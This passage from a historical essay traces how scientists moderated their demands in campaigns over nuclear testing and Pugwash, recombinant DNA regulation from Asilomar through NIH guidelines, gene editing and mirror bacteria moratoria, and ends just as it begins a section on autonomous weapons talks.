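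| Year | Demand, or settlement the scientists supported | Level | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | International ownership of dangerous atomic work, no national bombs | 5 | All atomic weapons and much civilian industry |
| 1955 | Renounce war, with nuclear disarmament as a first step | 5 | War itself |
| 1957 | Suspend tests as a first step | 4 | Testing |
| 1958 | End all tests under international control | 5 | Testing |
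| 1963 | Treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water | 5 | Some testing |
| 1966 | Freeze nuclear weapons in Europe (under discussion) | 4 | One region |
| 1972 | Treaty limiting missile defences | 3 | One class of weapons |

The nuclear scientists moderated mostly the scope of their demands, which shrank from war itself to one class of weapons. The level of their demands fell late and not very far, and the legal force stayed fairly high because they nearly always wanted a binding agreement. The moderation was in what they asked for first, as they never formally gave up the larger aim of abolishing war.

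Eight of the Manifesto's eleven signers appear in the list of participants who adopted the Vienna Declaration, so the shift to more moderate demands did not come from new people replacing the original signers either. Einstein and Joliot-Curie had died by then, and the physicist Percy Bridgman was the only living signer missing.

### How the leaders narrowed the programme

A small Continuing Committee ran Pugwash from December 1957, with Russell as chairman and the physicist Joseph Rotblat as its most active organiser. According to Kraft and Sachse, it chose the participants, often on a personal recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants could not say outside the room who had said what. The committee wanted a spread of political opinion among the Western scientists, and where possible it invited people with ties to their governments, partly to look neutral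 and partly to reach officials. The organisers were already managing appearances at the first meeting, which Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, attended after agreeing with Russell and Rotblat that he would not count as an official participant.

Soviet propaganda had used the word "peace" so heavily that many people in the West took it as a sign of a communist front, and Kraft and Sachse found that the leaders used it carefully. Russell's covering letter of 1959 still invited scientists to take up "common activities on behalf of peace". The accompanying questionnaire asked whether they preferred large open meetings, aimed at world opinion, or smaller and possibly private ones. Pugwash became known for the smaller kind.

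The dispute over money shows most clearly which demands the leaders would not make. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, had paid for the first three conferences. He saw them as part of his own wider series, in which scholars, businessmen and politicians would overcome the Cold War by talking. He wanted world peace, general disarmament and friendship with the Soviet Union, and in a 1958 television interview he likened the FBI to the Gestapo. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations in September 1959, Eaton telegraphed the scientists to urge them to endorse it immediately.

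Rabinowitch, by then the leading American in Pugwash, refused. He told Eaton that the conferences needed "self-restraint in public statements", especially those that might seem to favour one side, because they could not otherwise bring all scientists together. He also told Russell that immediate disarmament was unrealistic until international cooperation had made it possible. In June 1960 the committee noted that Eaton's pronouncements were making it hard to get grants from American foundations. The Ford Foundation had just turned Pugwash down, partly for being too political. That autumn the committee's American members announced in several newspapers and journals that the conferences were not Eaton's and that he would in future be only a guest. The Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem and argued for a milder response.

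Several theories of moderation fit parts of this story, and the dates help to choose between them. The scientists gained access to government too late for it to explain why they first narrowed their demands. According to Kraft and Sachse, Washington and London began to find the Pugwash meetings useful, and to send people such as Henry Kissinger, Jerome Wiesner and Solly Zuckerman, with the Moscow conference of 1960. By then the scientists had already put a test ban first and postponed disarmament. They may still have trimmed their demands in the hope of access, since Pugwash aimed to reach governments from the beginning. But American officials had not already accepted the weaker demand. In 1957, the Federation of American Scientists reported an official message that called ending tests without wider arms limits and inspection a sacrifice "dangerous to accept".

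Financial pressure also came too late to explain the moderation. Ford's refusal followed the Vienna Declaration by more than a year, and the break with Eaton left Pugwash poorer for some time. Its American group wanted a budget of $50,000 in 1963 and usually had to manage on about half that. If Pugwash had cared only about survival, it might have kept Eaton as its rich patron.

Learning better explains the end of the 1946 plan. When only one country had a few bombs, inspectors could hope to account for all of them. By 1957 there were thousands, and scientists from both blocs agreed that nobody could be sure of finding every hidden one. The need to keep a broad membership best explains the refusal to endorse wider disarmament, because Rabinowitch gave that reason privately at the time. The reluctant members were mostly Americans, who faced congressional committees and hostile newspapers at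 home, and Pugwash would have been of little use without them. This closely resembles Underdal's law, in which the least enthusiastic indispensable party sets the limit.

Rabinowitch may have presented a fear of political attack as a principle. This is hard to check because the committee's minutes are often little more than lists of agenda items, and its members preferred to settle delicate matters in person or by telephone.

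### Pauling's public campaign

In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the Manifesto, began a petition for "an international agreement to stop the testing of nuclear bombs". About 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, and by early 1958 Pauling had presented the United Nations with more than 9,000 names from many countries.

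This demand matches the one in the Vienna Declaration, which Pauling helped to adopt that September, in level and scope. Pauling and the Pugwash leaders therefore differed far more in tactics than in demands. Pauling addressed voters and newspapers, stressed the harm fallout would do to children, and was willing to annoy the government. The Pugwash leaders preferred to speak privately with science advisers.

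In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security questioned Pauling about the petition. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* profile *Linus Pauling* (1960), he could have been cited for contempt of Congress and jailed. He did not soften his position. In April 1962 he joined a demonstration outside the White House against new atmospheric tests. The next day he protested again, then went inside for President Kennedy's dinner for Nobel laureates. Mian (2015), in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow*, thinks he may have been the only one of the 49 laureates there who had demonstrated. The following year he received the Nobel Peace Prize.

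In the early 1960s, Kraft and Sachse report, Pugwash's Continuing Committee came to regard Pauling, Szilard and even Russell as troublesome, and all three took less part. The clearest evidence suggests that their outspokenness hurt the quieter scientists, though it may also have made officials more willing to listen to moderates such as Rabinowitch. In 1961 the same Senate subcommittee published a study accusing communists of exploiting the Pugwash conferences. It gave twelve pages to Eaton and attacked Russell too, so the moderates suffered for the opinions of their most radical associates. The damage was limited because the new Kennedy administration was friendlier and some of its senior advisers had attended the conferences.

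### Defeat or influence

In *Crucified on a Cross of Atoms*, a 2011 article on the test ban, the historian Paul Rubinson gives the bleakest account of what the scientists achieved. He argues that they could gain influence in Washington only by upholding the nuclear deterrent, so those who defended the treaty in 1963 presented it as good for American security. Kennedy also promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and the weapons laboratories kept designing new warheads.

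Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science* (2008), describes how the government handled different kinds of critic. Officials questioned the loyalty of scientists who gave moral reasons for disarmament, and countered those who gave technical reasons by promoting other scientists with equally technical objections. Sometimes they took over their critics' arguments. The result was "the consistent defeat of scientists' dissent", and the Cold War ended for reasons unrelated to scientists or nuclear weapons. In *Redefining Science* (2016), Rubinson again concludes that the government withstood the scientists' efforts.

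Other scholars give Pugwash considerable credit. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, single out Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, which traces a role for Pugwash in the treaty on missile defence and in the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Emanuel Adler described Pugwash as a kind of switchboard that connected experts across the two blocs, and Bernd Kubbig called its scientists icebreakers. Surprisingly, the most favourable list of achievements comes from Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*. It reports that people closely involved in the negotiations directly credited the conferences for both the test ban and the missile defence treaty, and that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons.

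Rubinson's two opinions are compatible because they rest on different measures of success. The scientists failed to bring about disarmament, since the world had about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, more than ten times as many as at the time of the first conference. They may have had some success in making the arms race safer, though it is unclear how much of that would have happened without them.

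Pugwash's best-documented contribution to the test ban concerned underground tests, which the final treaty did not cover. By 1962 the main obstacle to a complete ban was that a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and Soviet leaders regarded such visits as spying. At the Pugwash conference in London that September, a few American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the number of visits. Khrushchev took up the idea in December, in a letter offering Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. But Washington wanted more inspections, and the two sides settled for a partial ban. The Pugwash newsletter (1964) noted that the inspection dispute was still blocking an extension to underground tests.

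Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* suggests a rival explanation for the treaty as signed, which is that Khrushchev accepted a ban on atmospheric tests once Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably mattered too. Pugwash may still have contributed by teaching both governments what seismographs could do, but the treaty's existence is weak evidence that it did.

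The case for influence on missile defence is stronger, because Soviet officials began with the opposite view. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues found this strange, since defending one's people seemed plainly good. The argument continued at later conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash. As late as 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same reasoning when he heard it from President Johnson's team. Five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. Several of the Soviet scientists in these discussions had direct links to the Kremlin and could have passed the idea on.

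Even so, the Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. Their own system around Moscow was expensive and not very good, and they had cause to fear an American one. The exchanges probably better explain why the leaders could describe their interest in those terms by 1972 than why they had that interest.

The evidence for Pugwash's influence in the 1980s is mostly testimony. Politicians risk nothing by sending a conference a warm message, and members of Pugwash wrote many of its histories. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash probably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but many of the relevant papers remain classified. The organisation's own claims were fairly modest. Pugwash (1976) claimed "positive contributions" on the test ban and missile defence but admitted to "only little progress" against the danger of nuclear war, and Pugwash (1980)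 called the impact of its publications "difficult to measure".

### What protest changed

Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) examines how public protest affected American arms control policy from the 1950s to the 1980s. Knopf finds that protest could push a reluctant administration into negotiating by threatening its electoral prospects, strengthening supporters of arms control in Congress, and supplying ideas that officials could use in their own disputes. Protest had much less effect on the terms once talks had begun.

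The test ban fits this pattern well. Fear of fallout helped persuade the Eisenhower administration to negotiate in 1958, and the nuclear powers stopped testing from that November until September 1961. But demonstrators had little to say about how many seismic stations the Soviet Union should accept. The eventual treaty removed the fallout that most demonstrators had complained about, and the movement shrank soon afterwards. Scientists who wanted a complete ban then had to argue for it without a mass movement behind them.

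The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s was a larger test. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This demand is level 4 and covers whole arsenals, yet it was simple enough for a petition. Forsberg had designed it to unite peace groups that were each campaigning against a different weapon, so in this case a broader coalition came with a broader demand. Perhaps a million people marched for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That month the Reagan administration, which had been slow to negotiate, opened talks on strategic weapons.

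In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after amendments that made it easier to support. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Members could thus please both the freeze movement and the Pentagon. In the arms talks, the administration proposed reductions instead of a freeze. Reductions sounded more ambitious and allowed it to keep building weapons in the meantime.

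Knopf's distinction helps reconcile Pauling with Pugwash. A petition could make a president want an agreement, and a working group could suggest what to put in it. If both are necessary, the insiders' narrower requests were more useful when the public was also pressing for an agreement. But few scientists could do both jobs, and Pugwash never agreed on how far it should try to. In the late 1970s its executive committee was still divided over how much Pugwash should "go public", according to Pugwash (1979).

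### Fallout, stability and nuclear winter

The scientists emphasized different dangers at different times, and each choice suited some remedies better than others. The public found fallout the easiest danger to understand. In 1954 Rotblat began calculations that showed the American government had greatly understated the radioactivity from its tests, and the Arms Control Association credits the press coverage with increasing public outrage. The first Pugwash conference's estimates were less dramatic than the headlines. It calculated that six years of tests would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over the next 30 years, on top of some 10 million that would occur anyway, and warned that the true figure might be several times higher or lower. No one would be able to tell which patients were the extra ones. In their main statement the participants called the hazard small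 compared with natural ones, but the committee that made the estimate pointed out that fallout harmed people whose governments had never agreed to the tests.

The danger of fallout persuaded many voters and scientists, and governments without nuclear weapons had obvious reasons to care about it. But it was a flawed argument against the arms race, because a government could fully meet the objection by testing underground.

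Strategic stability appealed to a much smaller audience. The argument starts from deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and believes that 200 must reach their targets to deter an enemy. If a surprise attack destroys four-fifths of its force, it still has the 200 it needs. But if the enemy builds a shield that stops half of them, only 100 arrive, and the country has to double its arsenal to feel as safe as before. It may also suspect that the enemy is preparing to strike first, because a partial shield works best against a force already reduced by an attack. The Vienna Declaration contains an early hint of this reasoning in its warning that "unfounded faith in defensive measures" could contribute to a war.

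This framing persuaded weapons experts, officials in Washington and eventually the Soviet leadership. It was less successful in the US Senate, which split evenly in 1969 over an American missile defence system, and the vice president cast the deciding vote in favour of the system. Some of the public opposition came from suburban residents who simply did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. The argument's drawback was that scientists who used it were treating retaliation as something to protect. They were asking governments to keep their missiles usable, which is close to what Rubinson means by upholding the deterrent.

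Nuclear winter seemed to offer a way out of that bargain. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. A first strike might therefore ruin the attacker even if nobody fired back. Sagan concluded that both sides should reduce their arsenals below the size that could cause a nuclear winter, a far larger demand than a limit on missile defences.

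Historians have largely dismissed the theory of nuclear winter as a political force, but *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) finds that it influenced the American debate, despite fierce scientific and political disputes, and resonated in the Soviet Union. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible and argued that this strengthened the case for its existing policy, including missile defence. Critics soon produced models with milder cooling. Soviet scientists had also run models, and Gorbachev later recalled the findings as a reason for wanting to end the arms race. This is only one leader's recollection, and he had many other reasons, including the cost of the weapons. The idea that a nuclear war would harm every country returned in the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined.

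## Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to guidelines to lobbying against a law

The nuclear scientists had to persuade governments to stop building bombs, but the molecular biologists of the 1970s were worried about their own experiments, which they could stop themselves. The experiments usually put recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, into bacteria that would copy it. Biologists feared that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might escape from a laboratory with added genes for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and spread them.

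### From a pause to matched precautions

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague telephoned to object to putting such a hybrid into a bacterium that grows in people's guts, and Berg postponed that part of the work. The concern persisted, and in June 1973 participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and recommend action (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). This request was level 1 on the demand scale. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee made much stronger demands.

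In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment voluntarily, until they understood the hazards better or could stop the new molecules from spreading. The first type would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The signers asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the work, to set up a committee to evaluate the hazards, develop ways to reduce them and write guidelines.

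About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with containment based on risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk", and sorted experiments into four classes.

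| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces spray | Copying frog DNA in the safest bacteria available |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from tumour viruses or mammals |
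| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another antibiotic |

They still wanted colleagues to defer three kinds of experiments altogether: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Using weakened bacteria was the meeting's main technical idea, and the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner was its most forceful advocate. Physical and biological barriers multiply each other's effect. If one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory, and one in 100 million of a weakened strain can survive outside, then only one in 100 trillion does both, provided the two chances are independent. A laboratory with a weaker strain could therefore use simpler rooms without increasing the danger.

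Asilomar lowered the demand from level 4 to level 3 for most of the work that the letter had halted, but it also widened the demand's scope. The letter had asked for a halt to two types of experiment and left most others alone. After Asilomar, nearly all recombinant work came with precautions, and some researchers were dismayed to learn that they would need expensive containment rooms.

The large meeting approved a statement that its least enthusiastic members would not accept. Brenner proposed a test vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and almost everyone agreed. When Berg put the whole statement to a show of hands, four or five people opposed it, including two signers of the 1974 letter. James Watson wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions, and Stanley Cohen refused to approve wording he had not seen. One cautious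 member, the virologist Andrew Lewis, had more success. He would not sign the first report of the panel on animal viruses, which relied mostly on existing cancer-laboratory rules, and wrote a minority report asking colleagues to wait for safer carriers. The panel amended its report a day later, and the final statement reserved most experiments with viral DNA for weakened bacteria.

Fear of outsiders also encouraged agreement. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin described the lawsuits an accident could bring and suggested that even the secretary of labor might have authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, the scientists then became more determined to show they could finish the job themselves.

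### The questions Asilomar left out

David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the conference by setting aside the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes this as part of a wider effort to limit the discussion to technical risks. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but did not. The press was already arguing about human genetic engineering in the early 1970s, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows.

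Signer belonged to a group within Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists. On the third day of the conference, the group circulated an open letter. They did not believe that molecular biologists could wisely regulate the technology alone, and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had a real part in the decision. Several members of the group were bacterial geneticists, so they understood the science. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The group wanted to change who made the decision, which containment measures such as air locks could not do.

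The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Experts in viruses and plasmids could produce a list of precautions in three and a half days, but they could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human embryos in that time. However, the narrow agenda left the other questions for less friendly meetings. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not its particular rules.

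Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question of who should decide. *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (Distillations, 2025) recounts that in 1976 Harvard University needed the city's permission to build a special laboratory for recombinant work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of a Frankenstein crawling out of the laboratory. On 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council debated a total ban on the research at Harvard and MIT in a televised meeting, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

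The council did not impose the ban. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the two universities agreed to halt experiments at the second-highest containment level while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. Because the board had heard from scientists on both sides and its members had no recombinant experiments to protect, its conclusion is some evidence that the NIH rules were reasonable and not merely convenient for biologists. Local rules did not drive the research away, either. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits policies on public involvement with helping to make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology.

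### The campaign against a federal law

Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in July 1975, had to turn the Asilomar statement into working rules. The NIH committee had adopted the statement as an interim code the day after the conference ended, and it spent most of the year on a fuller version. Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, NIH hurried the final text out before completing an environmental review partly because scientists were losing their commitment to the voluntary rules and dissidents in several towns were threatening to win local prohibitions if no federal standard appeared. The dissidents' push for prohibitions thus helped the moderates get the federal guidelines they wanted.

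The 1976 guidelines were not law, but researchers who broke them could lose their NIH grants. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. Companies did not have to follow them, but most did.

That gap was the main argument for a statute. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that Fredrickson's staff at NIH drafted the first and most modest bill, which would have applied temporary federal rules everywhere and prevented towns from adding their own. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's version in April 1977, then revised it radically.

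Most biologists had paid little attention until that winter. On 23 February NIH invited leading scientists to read extracts from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Two weeks later protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences, chanting "We will not be cloned". Scientific societies and individual biologists then began to lobby Congress, with Cohen heavily involved. In the summer more than a hundred participants in the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, whose 1973 attendees had raised the alarm, signed a letter warning Congress against unnecessarily restrictive legislation.

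The biologists who campaigned against a law got the outcome they wanted. Kennedy's bill cleared its committee in July, but the Senate leadership set it aside in October. A House bill cleared committee the following year, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. The biologists may deserve only part of the credit, because Congress was also divided over whether local governments should be free to set stricter rules.

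The biologists had not obviously reversed themselves, since most signers of the 1974 letter had never asked for a statute. Guidelines should also have been easier to revise than a law, but NIH had not written a procedure for revising them, and Fredrickson admits they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. A badly drafted law might still have taken longer to change.

| Year | What leading biologists asked for | Addressee | Level | Legal force |
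|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Study the hazards and recommend action | National Academy of Sciences | 1 | None |
| 1974 | Defer two types of experiment | Scientists everywhere | 4 | None |
| 1975 | Match containment to risk, and defer the most dangerous work | Scientists everywhere, until national codes existed | 3, with some 4 | None at first |
| 1977 | Reject a restrictive law and leave the NIH guidelines in place | Congress | 3 | Condition of funding |
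| 1981 | Turn the guidelines into a voluntary code | NIH | 3 | None |

The last request in the table was a clear case of moderation. It came from Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, who had attended the conference. They proposed to lower the containment required for most experiments and to remove every penalty for ignoring the rules, but to keep the list of prohibited experiments.

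### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH began revising the guidelines in January 1977 and published the new version in December 1978, after two rounds of public hearings. The new version exempted many experiments that NIH now considered harmless, reduced the containment required for others, and added a procedure for making further changes. The secretary of health, education and welfare also broadened the advisory committee by adding 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

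Later revisions were easier to measure because they centred on K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that researchers used in about 80 per cent of recombinant experiments, according to Johnson. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for many of these experiments and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. In November it relaxed more requirements. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 and a few other host organisms from the guidelines. If K-12's share had not changed, roughly four-fifths of recombinant experiments were now exempt.

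NIH did not accept the voluntary code. In February 1982 its broadened committee, which included many non-scientists, voted 17 to 3 for a proposal by Susan Gottesman that kept the remaining rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money and still required prior approval for some experiments. The rules therefore kept more legal force than two leading biologists had wanted.

LeRoy Walters, a long-serving member of the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed recombinant research by two or three years at most. Some laboratories were delayed more than others, because work on tumour viruses and mammalian genes needed rooms that few universities had.

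### Evidence or self-interest

The official explanation is that biologists learned the danger was small. Several meetings support it. In August 1976 NIH gathered infection specialists in Bethesda, Maryland, who thought it very unlikely that K-12 could become an epidemic strain. A larger workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 reached a similar conclusion. In January 1978 American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that bacteria carrying viral DNA were no more dangerous than the virus itself, and usually less so.

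Direct experiments came later, including one by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) described in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). EMBO's researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, to other DNA and tested whether the result could infect mouse cells. None of the recombinant molecules was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so. EMBO had these results by February 1980, so they can help to explain what followed the main revision of December 1978 but not the revision itself.

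Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) is less flattering, arguing that scientists used the meetings to protect their autonomy and an emerging industry. Wright argues that they focused on the risk of an epidemic, which was the easiest to dismiss convincingly, and paid less attention to other risks, such as infections among laboratory workers. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge citizens' board, also emphasizes the role of politics in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

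The dates give this account some support. NIH started its revision five months before Falmouth. EMBO's advisers had decided by February 1976, before the guidelines existed and before they had run any risk experiments, that rules should be no stricter than the American draft. The advisers also had competitive reasons. When the 1974 letter appeared, some Europeans suspected that American laboratories wanted to stop others from adopting a technique they had already exploited. By late 1977, American laboratories were the ones being held back. French officials approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory, although American rules required the highest level of containment for it, and EMBO's John Tooze told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing work that Americans could not. NIH agreed to the Ascot meeting soon afterwards.

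The lobbying of 1977 is even harder to explain by learning. Biologists became active when they saw the penalties in the bills, rather than in response to new data about bacteria. Many had never believed in the danger, so they did not need evidence to reassure them. Kevin Struhl, a Harvard biologist who had done recombinant DNA experiments himself, recalls in *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001), a review of Fredrickson's memoir, that virtually all the people doing the work thought the hazards negligible and followed the rules "grudgingly".

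Commercial interest is a weaker explanation than the wish for autonomy. Cohen disclosed the gene-splicing method to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the moratorium letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent in November. Stanford officials worried about how it would look to file while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg, who disliked patenting academic work, feared publicity would derail the safety discussion. Cohen's co-inventor, Herbert Boyer, founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. But both inventors had signed the moratorium letter, which restricted their own kind of experiment. Cohen said he would not personally profit from the patent, and he declined to join Genentech.

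Most biologists who wrote to Congress in 1977 had no company to protect, though this was changing. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* dates the founding of Biogen, another early biotechnology company, to 1978, and notes that drug companies were funding university laboratories.

Genentech also succeeded without waiting for looser rules. In early 1977 several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and the laboratory kept working with the resulting bacteria for weeks after learning of the breach. Boyer instead hired chemists to build the gene artificially, which avoided the restrictions on natural human DNA. By September 1978, three months before NIH published its revision, the company and its collaborators had bacteria that made insulin.

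The best evidence for learning comes from people who changed their minds. In 1974 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's, and stopped some of his own experiments. He then spent much of the next two years trying to make a weakened strain of *E. coli*. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that this work had persuaded him that the K-12 strain posed no danger to people. By the beginning of 1979, Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped start the debate, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

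Some of what they learned was already known to other specialists. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the molecular biologists had too little time, or too little background in infectious disease, to absorb it. In 1977, researchers discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove. This made it much less likely that random pieces of animal DNA would work in *E. coli*.

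Learning about the risks better explains which rules NIH relaxed first, and why people as cautious as Curtiss and Singer agreed. It also fits the 1975 Asilomar statement, which said that standards should be stricter at first and change with the assessment of risk, so lower containment in 1981 met the same demand as higher containment in 1975. Biologists' desire to protect their autonomy better explains why they mobilised when they did, and why they fought a law harder than they had fought the guidelines. It even explains some of their strictness in 1975, when setting tough rules themselves looked like the best way to keep officials out. Commercial prospects probably mattered more after 1978.

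Recombinant research has caused no epidemic since, but that doesn't show what anyone believed in 1977 or how good their reasons were. Watson needed no new evidence to dismiss the moratorium, and Distillations quotes him calling it "a silly emotional response".

### Gene editing and mirror bacteria

Later coalitions have treated Asilomar as a model, including the AI researchers who agreed on principles there in 2017. The 2023 pause letter cites those principles. Two later biology cases are useful checks because the coalitions' demands did not change in the same way.

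The first concerns a subject that Baltimore had set aside, the genetic modification of people. By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts, the NIH committee soon moved on to reviewing experiments that put DNA into patients. Heritable editing goes further by changing an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In March 2015 Berg and Baltimore co-wrote, with others, an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged any clinical attempt while society discussed the implications. That December the organisers of an international summit, chaired by Baltimore, called clinical use irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and there was broad social agreement.

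In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. The following March, Berg and 17 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use of such editing, under which no country would allow it for an initial period of perhaps five years. Baltimore did not sign. In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry association, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year moratorium.

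All these demands are at about level 4 and cover clinical use, not laboratory research. The level and scope stayed the same, while the requests became more specific about timing and about what governments should do. Each coalition was different, so this does not show one group hardening its position. The 2025 signers also gave up little. Their members mostly develop treatments that make non-heritable changes to a patient's own cells, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business, so their commercial interest favours a strict demand.

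The second check, mirror bacteria, is more recent. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise or digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to support attempts. This is level 5 with a condition, and the scope is narrow because the scientists did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

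Some of the researchers asking for a ban on mirror cells had previously hoped to build one. The demand held over the following year, when debate was mainly about how far short of a living cell research should stop. However, researchers gave up little by keeping to it. Recombinant DNA was useful to thousands of laboratories from the beginning, while a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and had few obvious uses. Researchers also could not easily repeat EMBO's polyoma test with a mirror bacterium, because the only direct test would require making one.

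## Killer robots: from a ban to prohibitions plus regulation

Like mirror bacteria, killer robots did not yet exist when campaigners first asked for a ban on them, but several armies wanted them and could expect to have them soon. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) defines autonomous weapons, as they are more formally called, as weapons that detect and attack targets based on sensor data. A person switches the weapon on, but the sensor data then determine exactly what it hits, where and when, without further human approval.

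Governments have discussed killer robots since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols restricting particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They last adopted a new protocol in 2003, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

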